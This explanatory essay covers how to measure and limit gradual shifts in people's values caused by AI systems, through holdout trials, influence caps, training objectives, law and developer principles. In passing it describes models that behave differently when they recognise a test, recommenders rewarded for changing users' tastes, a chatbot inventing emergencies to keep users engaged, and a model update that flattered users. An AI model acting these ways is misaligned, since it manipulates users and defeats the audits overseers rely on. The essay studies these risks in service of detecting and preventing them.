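Records from before people used AI are the best-protected baseline, since nothing a system does in 2030 can change how people answered a survey in 2015. The General Social Survey has surveyed Americans since 1972, and the World Values Survey has covered many countries since 1981. Both can show that values have changed, but they can't by themselves show that AI was the cause, because many other things have changed too. They also cover only what researchers thought to ask, so they have no answers from 1985 about how people would feel if a friend consulted software before every serious conversation.

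Researchers could still collect broader material, such as long interviews and children's handwritten essays, from people who have hardly used AI. Such people are becoming rarer and less typical of the population, so material collected ten years from now would be much less useful. Individuals can also keep their own baseline by writing down what they want from the next few years and leaving the page with a friend.

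Measures of diversity catch changes that an average misses. If half the population moves half a standard deviation one way and the other half moves the same distance the other way, the spread grows but the average stays the same. A detector also needs the average, because the spread does not change if everyone moves together. For answers that follow a bell curve, a study would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect a 2% narrowing of the spread. Data on the diversity of people's writing is easier to collect but also easier to misread, as the error over text length showed.

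Outside auditors could examine each new version of a model before its release. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes giving a model the same test questions repeatedly over time and labeling each result with the conditions under which it holds and an expiry date. In the retraining example, successive versions differ by only 0.005 standard deviations. If a model's answers vary as much as people's do, an auditor would need about 630,000 answers from each version to detect that difference. Collecting that many answers is feasible with a model, though it would be impractical with people.

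The auditor also has to compare each version with an archived original. Each of a hundred successive versions could differ negligibly from the one before it, and the last could still be half a standard deviation from the original. Even a perfect audit of the model wouldn't measure how far people follow it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

### How many people a holdout group needs

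To find out what an AI system causes, researchers need a *holdout group*, people chosen at random to go without it. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the gap between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

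Detecting a gap of 0.02 after one year takes about 39,000 people per group. If the drift continues at the same rate, the gap reaches 0.1 after five years, and about 1,600 people per group are enough. Waiting makes the study 25 times smaller but lets the drift continue.

The calculation assumes that the influence reaches only one group. In practice, people without AI talk to friends who have it and read text it helped write. If they receive half the influence this way, the gap between the groups is half as large and the study needs four times as many people. The table shows this and some other complications.

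| Conditions | People per group for a gap of 0.02 after one year | People per group for a gap of 0.1 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Groups fully separate | 39,000 | 1,600 |
| Groups separate, and each person's earlier answers known | 20,000 | 800 |
| Researchers test 19 values at once | 74,000 | 3,000 |
| Holdout group receives half the influence through friends | 157,000 | 6,300 |
| Holdout group goes without only a feature that carries a quarter of the influence | 627,000 | 25,000 |

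Drift is easier to detect when researchers know people's earlier answers, because they can subtract differences that existed from the start. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between earlier and later answers. Testing 19 values requires more data because each test has to meet a stricter threshold. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each value, the tests would produce about one false alarm on average.

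Assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils reduces the leakage between friends. But pupils at one school resemble each other, so each additional pupil adds less information. With 100 pupils in a school and 5% of the variation in a value lying between schools, the five-year study needs about 9,300 pupils, or 94 schools, in each group. Assigning individual pupils would require fewer, 6,300 in each group, if half the influence leaked across. However, the larger study would measure something close to the full effect rather than about half of it.

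Most studies of AI are far smaller than this. The three-week chatbot trial had 1,364 people, or about 340 in each of its four groups if they were divided evenly. The smallest gap a study of that size can reliably detect is about 0.21 standard deviations, which would take more than ten years to build up at 0.02 a year. A company with over a billion users could reach 39,000 people by including less than 0.004% of them. Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the data on how people use AI over time, so the organisations best able to run the study might also be embarrassed by its results.

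Long trials also lose participants. If half have left by the fifth year, researchers must recruit twice as many at the start. Recruiting more doesn't help if those who leave differ from those who stay, for instance because the service has come to suit the latter. Participants may also behave differently if they know that researchers are watching. Simulated users avoid these problems, but according to Mitchell and colleagues, simulations become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the data they are built on.

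Google has already measured a slow change in its users. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described experiments in which Google showed groups of people different search ads for a time, then showed everyone the same ads and compared how often each group clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from a change in the users themselves. Those who had seen poor ads had learned to ignore ads, and Google later halved the number it showed on mobile searches.

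The video service in the earlier example could use this method by offering both groups the same mix of documentaries and clips. But Google had a business reason to act, because users who ignore advertisements bring in less money. A company that found it had made its users easier to please would see the change as a success.

### Withholding a useful tool

A holdout group also raises an ethical problem. If an AI tutor helps children learn, a five-year study withholds that help from at least 1,600 of them, and they cannot repeat those years. Random assignment is easier to defend as long as nobody knows whether the tutor does more good than harm. Doctors use the same reasoning in clinical trials, and stop a trial early when one treatment is clearly better.

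The safeguard of stopping a study as soon as the benefit is clear could hide long-run harms. A tutor may improve students' exam results within eight weeks, while a loss of persistence could take two years to appear.

Researchers could instead pay adults to stop using the system. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported somewhat higher well-being, and many used Facebook less after the payments ended. But people who accept such an offer may differ from those who refuse, and hardly anyone would agree to stop for five years.

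A company could also let everyone use the tool but turn off one feature for the holdout group, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Participants would give up much less, but if the feature accounts for a quarter of the tool's influence, the study would need sixteen times as many people as one that withholds the whole tool. Only a large company could run it, perhaps with outsiders choosing the measures and publishing the results. For children, the fairest design may be to introduce a tutor in different schools at different times, since every school eventually gets it. The comparison then lasts only until the last school joins.

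### A cap and a budget for influence

Once someone can measure drift, they need to decide how much to allow. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline path, meaning the way those preferences would have developed under some reference system or none. If Δ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those on the baseline path at step t, the limits are

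Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap, δmax, to limit the speed of change and the budget, B, to limit the total. The formulas don't quite do this, because Δ(t) is a distance from the baseline path, so a system could use its whole allowance in the first step. Limiting the speed would also require a limit on how much Δ changes from one step to the next.

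A person's shift also keeps using up the budget after it has stopped growing. Suppose each step is a year, the cap is 0.2 standard deviations and the budget is 2. A person who drifts by 0.02 a year reaches the cap after ten years, having used 1.1 of the budget. If the system then holds its influence steady, the existing shift uses another 0.2 each year and exceeds the budget in year 15. The rule would count a lasting change against the system even if the person welcomed it. A system could also meet both limits while being equally likely to push someone strongly in either direction, because the person's expected preferences would not change.

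These faults look fixable, but limiting the shift in each person's lifetime has a deeper weakness, because shifts can still add up across generations. Suppose the cap is again 0.2 standard deviations, and the baseline for each child is how the child would grow up without the system among the adults of the time. The first generation shifts by 0.2. Its children start from their parents' values, so their baseline has already moved by 0.2, and the system may move them by another 0.2. After five generations, without the system exceeding anyone's limit, the average person is a full standard deviation from the original average, further in the direction of the drift than about 84% of the first population.

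To catch this, the rule also needs a historical baseline, set at the values people held before the system arrived. With a cap of 0.2, the rule would then raise an alarm in the second generation, but it would also raise one for the change in American attitudes to interracial marriage. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that assistants built around past preferences could anchor people to values "which are slowly becoming obsolete". Kanwal and Tran likewise accept that comparing people with how they would have developed undisturbed is not enough if that development already includes addiction or discrimination.

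A historical baseline works better as an alarm than as a limit. Crossing it could require a company to explain the change and let outsiders investigate, but would not require anyone to reverse it. The limit on each person would still apply. For a school tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one taught by a human.

### Changing what the system optimizes

Developers could also reduce a system's incentive to change people instead of waiting for the effects. Carroll and colleagues tried this with their simulated users. They trained a model on records of past choices to predict, before a new recommender was released, how it would change users' preferences. They then trained a recommender both to engage users and to choose items they would have liked with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

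Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender lowered engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the score judged by users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. A company would notice the lost engagement in its revenue, but might never measure the improvement by users' initial preferences.

A company also can't look up its users' true preferences, which the researchers could do in their simulation. When Carroll and colleagues relied on their trained model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender first. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.2 when the true score was 3.4, so it understated the harm. A penalty on change also penalises good changes, such as coming to love an unfamiliar author. And a model that can predict how to avoid shifting someone's tastes could help another developer shift them.

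*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove the reward for change without penalising change itself. The developer marks part of the world, such as the user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that its proper state is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily do harm. In training, the system receives the score it would have earned if the delicate part had followed a baseline path.

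For example, suppose a robot is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. The robot scores 1 for taking the long way round, or 10 for pushing the person into the river and taking the short path. Under the new objective, it calculates its score as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot may take the short path. In the earlier video service example, the method scores clips by the user's original taste. The documentaries then score far higher, so the service has no reason to change that taste.

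Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. All three slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. They lost little accuracy and took less than 15% more training time. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive is enough only if people's preferences are fairly resistant to unintended influence, and Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove.

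The method also needs a trustworthy baseline path, and experiments alone cannot establish what would have happened along that path beyond one step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses the example of a reluctant poet to show that judging by the preferences someone would have had anyway can still produce bad advice. Even so, the method adds only 15% to training time and seems worth trying on real recommenders.

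Mitchell and colleagues suggest going further and training systems directly on measures of users' long-term well-being. This could improve on training for clicks, but it would make those measures less reliable for detecting drift. A system rewarded for low loneliness scores might make people less lonely, or it might teach them to describe themselves as less lonely. Any developer who trains on such measures should keep other well-being measures out of training, and preferably have someone else control them.

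### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers selling or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

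Under the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to be banned, the technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or hardship, if this distorts people's behaviour in a harmful way. That ban does not require deception, so it may protect children better.

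The law's preamble, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions harms "accumulated over time", so the law was clearly written with slow harm in mind. But drift fits the ban's conditions poorly. A service that gradually leads people to prefer clips may use no deceptive technique, and it may be impossible to identify any single decision it distorted. Whether the change was harmful may depend on whose preferences count. The ban would be much easier to apply to a companion chatbot that invents emergencies to stop lonely users from logging off.

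Other parts of the Act require providers of "high-risk" systems to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. A tutor that grades pupils and uses the grades to steer their learning would probably count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the delay covers education. This monitoring is meant to show that a system still complies with the Act, so a provider could meet the requirement without knowing whether pupils had become less curious.

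The amendments to the AI Act, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, added two prohibitions. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that these apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images, not influence on preferences. The list of prohibitions can be revised, and in May 2026 the Commission reported on whether to change it.

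American laws on companion chatbots deal with more immediate dangers. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, with regular reminders for children to take a break. An early draft of California's law also restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction.

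Draft rules from China's internet regulator in December 2025 went further. They would bar companies from designing companions to replace social contact or make users dependent, and would require them to assess how dependent each user had become. This assessment comes closest to measuring a change in people, though companies would be assessing their own users without a comparison group.

None of these rules requires anyone to follow users for years or compare them with people who do not use the system. The rules also do not require companies to keep the older model versions that an auditor would need.

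### What developers promise

AI companies' own principles often address this concern more directly than the law does. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a model should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. It should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about their well-being is. As a test, the constitution suggests that something has probably gone wrong if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test resembles Colburn's objection to covert influence.

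OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits them from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda. In August 2025 the company said it did not judge ChatGPT by how much time people spent on it. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tests its most capable models for, whereas OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list of severe risks in April.

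A model that followed these sensible principles would be less likely to cause drift on purpose. But they describe how a model should behave in a conversation, and a company can check whether it follows them only by examining conversations. In the retraining example, every answer could be honest and open while a small bias accumulated over a hundred updates. None of these documents commits its company to keeping a long-running holdout group, or to withdrawing a model if users' values change.

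### Undoing a change

OpenAI has shown that a company can reverse an update quickly. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. By OpenAI's account, the new version had done well in automated tests and a user trial, and the company released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Public ridicule exposed the problem that the ratings had missed, because the change was sudden and obvious. Drift is gradual and harder to notice, so ridicule is less likely to expose it.

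Drift is harder to reverse once people are attached to what they have. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of those users may have objected only because they found GPT-4o more useful. But the episode fits a warning in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that retraining a system on people's latest preferences may not undo a change, because the people the system has changed may ask to stay as they are.

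A regulator is less exposed to such pressure. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and, where necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. This could stop further drift if someone had detected it, but withdrawing a model does not reverse the changes in its users. Most of the opinion change in persuasion experiments faded on its own within months, but a child who has grown up with the model has no earlier adult values to return to.

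Rival models give people alternatives and let researchers compare their effects. If users of one assistant become more solitary and users of another do not, researchers have a clue to the cause. The comparison is useful only if the models differ in the relevant way, but the leading ones have tended to influence people in similar directions. A government might therefore have to support a model that learns from different data or has a different objective, even if it is less popular.

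The right to leave an assistant matters because people who live without one are a natural comparison group for detecting drift. European law lets people move personal data they have given one company to another company, but this generally excludes what the first company has inferred about them. An assistant that has learned someone's habits over ten years is therefore hard to abandon. People can give up assistants altogether only if schools, employers and public offices still deal with those who don't use one. Once these institutions stop, the formal right to leave is of little use, and the last natural comparison group disappears.

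### Who sets the baseline

All these remedies give somebody the power to decide which changes count as drift. A government could define its citizens' present loyalties as the baseline and treat every new idea as a fault in the software. A company could choose a baseline that its own product already meets. Looking for a neutral standard does not help much. Franklin and colleagues point out that even the preferences people would have with full information and time to reflect depend on a prior view that calm reflection is the best guide, and some people think they are most themselves when feeling strong emotion.

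Neither using a baseline nor going without one is neutral. If nobody measures drift, the objective that a company chose for commercial reasons keeps shaping people, and the next generation takes the effects as normal. A public baseline at least gives people something specific to dispute. The danger is greatest when one body picks the baseline, takes the measurements and orders the remedy. A statistics office could run the surveys, universities could hold the archives, and a legislature could decide how to respond, with the data open to anyone who wants to challenge the choice of questions.

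A holdout group could help researchers judge changes as well as measure them. After, say, five years, researchers could show the results to people who had used an assistant and people who had not. If both groups thought the users' lives had improved, there would be little reason to intervene. If only the users thought so, their approval might be a product of the change, or the others might be failing to appreciate something they had never tried. The disagreement would not settle which group was right, but it would show which changes needed public debate while there were still people on both sides to take part.
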